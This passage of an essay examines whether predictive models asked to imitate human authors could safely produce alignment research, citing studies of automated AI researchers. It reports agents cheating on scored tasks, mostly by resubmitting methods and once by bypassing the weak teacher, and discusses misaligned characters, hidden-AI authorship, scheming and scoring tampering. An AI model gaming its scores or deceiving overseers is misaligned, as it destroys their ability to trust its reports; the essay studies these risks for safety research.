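Real training only approximates the formula. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that learns from pass-or-fail rewards often can't represent the ideal result, which would keep the relative probabilities of all the passing texts. With a weak penalty, training pushes the model towards fewer and fewer passing texts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes this narrowing as still pervasive in practice. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that a stronger penalty preserves variety but can lower scores in training.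 Developers who compete on scores therefore have a reason to keep the penalty weak. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain some regular patterns in how rewards rise during training.

Even when training works like conditioning, developers don't choose the condition directly. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and one that pretends to be helpful. They also give two reasons why training might produce something other than a predictor. First, it might keep only the machinery that the model uses to predict people who pursue goals. Mixing ordinary prediction into the training should make this less likely, because the model would still need the rest of its machinery. Second, a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward might be easier to store in the model than a detailed description of the right author.

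*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds a reason to expect the implicit request to change as models improve. Hubinger imagines four characters that a model could play. Two are AIs below human level that resemble AIs in fiction, and two are superintelligences that behave as the model guesses real ones would. Each pair has one aligned and one misaligned character. A weak model can try to play a superintelligence, but it does so badly and earns little reward. A stronger model does it well, so the same training favours the superintelligent characters over the fictional ones.

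None of the four characters is human, but the argument seems to extend to human authors. If the tasks reward performance beyond any human's ability, training will favour superintelligent characters over people as soon as the model can play them. A prompt full of newspapers about an AI ban would then have to outweigh what the model had learned from its rewards.

So far this is mostly a prediction. Hubinger writes that the misaligned characters seen by late 2025 were easy to detect and looked more like fiction, with over-the-top behaviour such as blackmail. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 10% to 15% chance of catastrophe from training that accidentally selects misaligned characters, and separately a 20% to 25% chance from long training on real-world tasks, which might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own.

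## Whether human-level work is enough to speed alignment research

Carefully asking a predictor for human research is worthwhile only if that research is useful. Hubinger and colleagues hope to get enough of it to align the next, stronger models, which they expect to help with what comes after. They also think people will probably need different techniques at different levels of capability, so a method that stops working at human level could still be enough for one stage.

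### Handing over to the next models

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues more generally for aiming at human-level research. If human researchers could eventually work out how to build a safe superintelligence on their own, then AIs that match the best of them could do it too, and much faster. If humans couldn't, such AIs might still make enough progress to build better AI researchers, which could solve the problem. Carlsmith admits that human-level research may never be enough, however much of it there is. People would then have to avoid building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human abilities.

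Handing alignment research over to models has its own risk, because an error at one stage can carry through to the next. If each generation of models has a 95% chance of correctly aligning its successor, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is about 60%. Predicted humans would help directly only with the first handover, so their work would have to make the next models reliable enough to continue without them.

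In practice, the plan also requires that the first models able to transform society be below top human level, that the research arrive before somebody builds a dangerous AI, and that people be able to tell whether the research is correct.

Time may be short once a predictor can write good alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it could also write research on making AI more capable, so its existence would probably bring dangerous AI closer. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. If they do arrive that soon, a project that spends two years designing its first safe request will be too late.

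Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest starting early, with whatever current models can do. A modest request would be a day's work from a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood, since people get far more done on their best days than on their worst. A long run of such days could be very useful, but asking for the whole run at once is risky. If one day in ten is this good and the days are independent, the chance of twenty in a row occurring naturally is 1 in 10^20, and a hidden AI would be a much better explanation. If the prior probability of a hidden AI is 1 in 10,000, asking for twenty separate days carries a total risk of only about 2% that any of the work comes from one.

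### What automated researchers have achieved

The closest evidence on how useful such labour is comes from AI agents that do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were asked to find better ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for humans who have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it possibly could.

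Two human researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. They came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared the results on a forum. Giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot, because agents without one quickly settled on similar ideas. Requiring a fixed workflow badly hurt their progress.

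The gains only partly carried over to other settings. On new kinds of task, the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while their second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

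In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score.

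Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and measured how much it closed the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. The best method for each problem closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). On all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

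Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. These researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%.

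The five agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. At about $4 an hour each, they cost roughly $130, not counting the chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues give.

However, the comparison gave the agents an advantage. They tried about 150 methods on each problem and learned from every score, whereas the researchers submitted a written idea and could not improve it. The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably due partly to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest between humans and AI. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and keeps the caveat that researchers at the leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas, since they may have more time, resources and incentive.

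Another test resembles the handover that Hubinger and colleagues have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Both figures cover only the ten problems, not alignment in general.

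Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in none of the methods they reported. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

In both studies, AI agents improved scores that a computer could measure, and they weren't predicting the work of human researchers in a world without advanced AI. The studies show how valuable cheap, fast research labour can be on problems of this kind, but they don't show that a predictor restricted to human authors could supply it.

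The 28 researchers are a closer match for the method than the agents are, because they submitted ideas they couldn't test, and a predictor can't run the experiments of the researchers it predicts. A user could run those experiments and ask for hundreds of ideas instead of 30, which would remove part of the agents' advantage.

But Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from one of the human ideas, and these runs reached about the same scores as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So predicted human ideas would probably add little to what agents can already do on measurable problems. They are more likely to help on problems without a score.

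### Checking work that has no score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they check whether a number goes up, as in both Anthropic studies. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge, but researchers can test each other's claims with new experiments, and their record of recognising good work is fairly strong. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples outside AI include philosophy and futurism. In alignment, conceptual research includes clarifying what an agent is and working out an overall argument that a system is safe.

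People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual work, and alignment researchers already disagree about which of their field's existing work is any good. Researchers in a world without advanced AI have to rely more on theory, so a user who asks for predictions of their work would get a lot of the research that is hardest to check.

AI agents have also had trouble with research that has no simple score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents wrote AI research papers. Neither paper was good enough to accept. The agents received critical reviews from other AIs but didn't use them to rethink their data or methods. The AI reviewers were right to reject both papers, but the case studies included no good paper for comparison, so the reviewers may reject everything.

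In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI-written alignment research could look convincing but be catastrophically wrong, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in an agent's research than in a human's. Some of these reasons apply more than others to a predictor of humans.

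| Why an agent's errors are hard to find | Does this apply to predicted humans? |
|---|---|
| Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain are the ones judges miss | Not for a pure predictor, but the problem returns if the user keeps only the outputs that reviewers like |
| Agents make mistakes that no human would make | Less, because a good predictor imitates human mistakes, although it also makes prediction errors of its own |
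| People may be unable to follow the argument | Less, because humans could have written it, although readers may need years to learn new concepts |
| Agents share weights and training data, so they tend to be wrong together | Yes, because one model predicts all the researchers |
| There is too much work to review properly | Yes |

Shared errors matter most when people combine many results to decide whether a new model is safe. Suppose ten papers find no sign that the model is scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal), and each paper's method would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten methods depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is false, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 5%. A single misconception in the predictor could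 affect the research from a hundred predicted worlds, even though that research may look like the work of a hundred independent communities.

Scientists usually find their mistakes by trying an idea and seeing what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that some alignment tasks may offer no safe way to do this. A developer can safely measure whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but the most direct way to find out whether a powerful AI would take control is to give it the opportunity, and if it does, the result comes too late to use. This problem is just as serious when humans do the research.

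When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can consider the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that imitates a trusted researcher so well that people would rely on its work even where they couldn't check it. Nobody yet knows whether imitation can be that good, but Carlsmith thinks experiments could help find out. A predictor of humans would have an advantage over an agent here, because people have long experience of how human researchers behave and where they tend to go wrong.

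This kind of trust can't exceed the user's confidence in the request, because a hidden AI's text would appear under the same trusted name. If there is a 9% chance that a hidden AI wrote the work, the user can be at most 91% confident that the trusted researcher wrote it. An honest researcher may also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

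Carlsmith would automate the empirical part of alignment research first. AI agents could then run many experiments on ways of checking conceptual work, such as having AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge or examining a model's internal activity for signs of deception. If the experiments led to good enough checks, people could trust agents with conceptual research too, and predicted humans would have little to add. Predicted humans would matter more if the better checks came too late or didn't work.

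### What text leaves out

A predictor can return what people in the predicted world wrote, but not their other achievements. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that this excludes policy victories and the growth of a research field. If governments in the predicted world agree to regulate AI, the agreement may be worth more than any document about it, but the user can't bring it into the real world. The same is true of the thousands of researchers trained in that world.

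A partial solution is to ask for an instruction manual on the policy work that succeeded. The manual would probably be more useful for the technical details of a treaty than for getting countries to sign it. The policy work succeeded in a world that the user deliberately made more favourable, so the advice may depend on a public that was already frightened of AI or on an accident that never happened in our world.

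Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor could also help users find the arguments most likely to persuade others to slow down. They warn that it might find equally persuasive arguments for something false, so users should be sure that a claim is true before using a predictor to promote it. Any strange step that people take on a predictor's advice also becomes part of the history that later predictions must account for. This makes a hidden AI slightly more plausible as an explanation and leaves less room for unlikely requests. They therefore recommend a few actions with broad effects over many with narrow ones.

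### Work that people still have to do

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls it "a very good plan" to have AI models research the hard parts of alignment, but argues that people must work on those parts too. Automation happens gradually, so human researchers will probably still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive. There may also be too little time to leave everything until the end, especially if companies are racing.

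Another of Hubinger's reasons is that somebody has to align the automated researcher, which may already require solving some of the hard problems. Having the model predict a human author's work partly avoids this, because a human author has human values. The developer still has to make sure that the model is a predictor and that the author it predicts is human.

People who have never worked on a problem also don't know what to ask for and can't give useful feedback on the answers. This matters even more for a predictor than for an agent, because a predictor's user has to decide which questions to ask, which results to test in the real world and how the results fit together. A small group of experts could easily spend years reading what a predictor produced in a week.

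### Less careful users

Even a developer who makes only safe requests can't control what others ask for. Trying a new prompt costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so once several companies have similar predictors, somebody will probably make an unsafe request. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this doesn't take bad intentions. A member of the developer's own team might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about the price of their shares in the year they plan to retire. Both requests are about a distant future, when an AI may well have written the text that the model is predicting.

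Suppose 20 organisations have such a model, and each has a 1% chance per month of making a disastrous request. The chance that at least one does so is about 45% after three months and 91% after a year. A careful developer therefore has only a few months to turn its predicted research into something that protects everyone. A cheap alignment method that the other organisations are willing to adopt would help, but protecting only the developer's own model would not protect against the others' requests.

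Hubinger and colleagues consider this one of the largest difficulties with the approach. They recommend filters that block obviously unsafe prompts, plans for testing and release, and strong security around the models and the knowledge of what they can do. They remain optimistic that a workable strategy exists.

Other kinds of AI also have careless users, but carelessness is a bigger problem when safety depends on the prompt. An assistant trained to refuse dangerous requests will refuse some of them no matter who asks, while a pure predictor continues whatever text it is given. Having the predictor imitate human authors also doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. A government could ask for weapon designs from a world where a global war had stopped AI development, and weapons designed by humans would still be dangerous.

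### Competing with unrestricted AI

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought that careful requests would put developers at little disadvantage until models surpassed the most capable humans. Most of the computing power used in training went into prediction, and they guessed that further training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. Because people can make long-term plans, a model that predicts people could too, so agents would have little advantage over it in planning.

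They saw a more serious problem with written reasoning, because the steps that work best for a model may not be those a human would choose. They considered asking for humans whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's, but the predictor is more likely to identify an author as an AI the more closely that author resembles one.

The mathematics of 2026 suggests that a user who insists on a human author can give up a lot of the ability now available. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. To write that much in five years, a hundred people would each have to produce about 93 lines a day, even if they already knew the proof, which nobody did. Systems trained for results have therefore already exceeded human work in parts of mathematics.

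The hope that the first transformative models would be below top human level already looks doubtful in mathematics. It is less clear in alignment research, where the agents in the August study beat what individual researchers could propose in eight hours. That is a much lower bar than what a hundred of the best researchers could do in five years. Where unrestricted AI is still below top human level, the ceiling doesn't reduce the quality of a predictor's work. The work may still take longer than an agent's, because an agent can run an experiment and learn from the result.

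A capable agent may also do worse on alignment research than its other abilities suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, underperforms on safety research tasks. If this is common among capable agents, a user loses less by relying on predictions of human alignment research instead of such an agent.

Whether it is worth accepting human-level work from a predictor depends mainly on how likely an agent's research is to contain a disastrous flaw that nobody notices. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of producing the necessary research in time, ignoring such flaws, while predicted humans have a 50% chance. If the request to the predictor also has a 10% risk of returning a hidden AI's text, the predicted humans succeed 45% of the time. The agent is more likely to succeed if the chance of a disastrous flaw in its work is below about 36%.

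The chance of a disastrous flaw is very low for a mathematical proof, because a computer can check the proof no matter who wrote it. The same is roughly true of experiments with clear scores, as long as the agent can't tamper with them. Insisting on a human author for work like this gives up a lot of capability for little extra safety. The chance could be much higher for an argument that a superintelligence will keep the goals its developers gave it.

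People who expect agents to be deceptive also have a reason to prefer a pure predictor. In November 2025, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from prediction training alone at 1% to 5%, down from 5% to 10% in early 2024. Hubinger lowered the estimate because models trained this way had remained predictors even as they grew much larger. The new estimate is far below Hubinger's 2024 estimate for long training on real-world tasks.

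Hubinger and colleagues add that it helps to understand how a method might fail. They compare choosing a method to choosing a material for the longest bridge ever built. If a computer simulation favours steel over concrete but is known to be worse at modelling steel, an engineer who worries about what the simulation has missed might reasonably choose concrete. They think predictors are easier to reason about than most other kinds of AI, so predictors' dangers are less likely to come as a surprise.

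A developer who relies on predicted human research has to keep a model that only predicts, which may mean giving up much of the further training that makes current systems useful. A company in a close race would probably refuse, because its competitors could use agents that run their own experiments while its own staff were reading predicted papers. That loss is easier to accept for a government or company that has a year or two to spare, or whose competitors have agreed to slow down. Even then, it would make sense to use agents for proofs and measurable experiments, and to reserve the predicted humans for conceptual questions on which nobody trusts an agent's answer.
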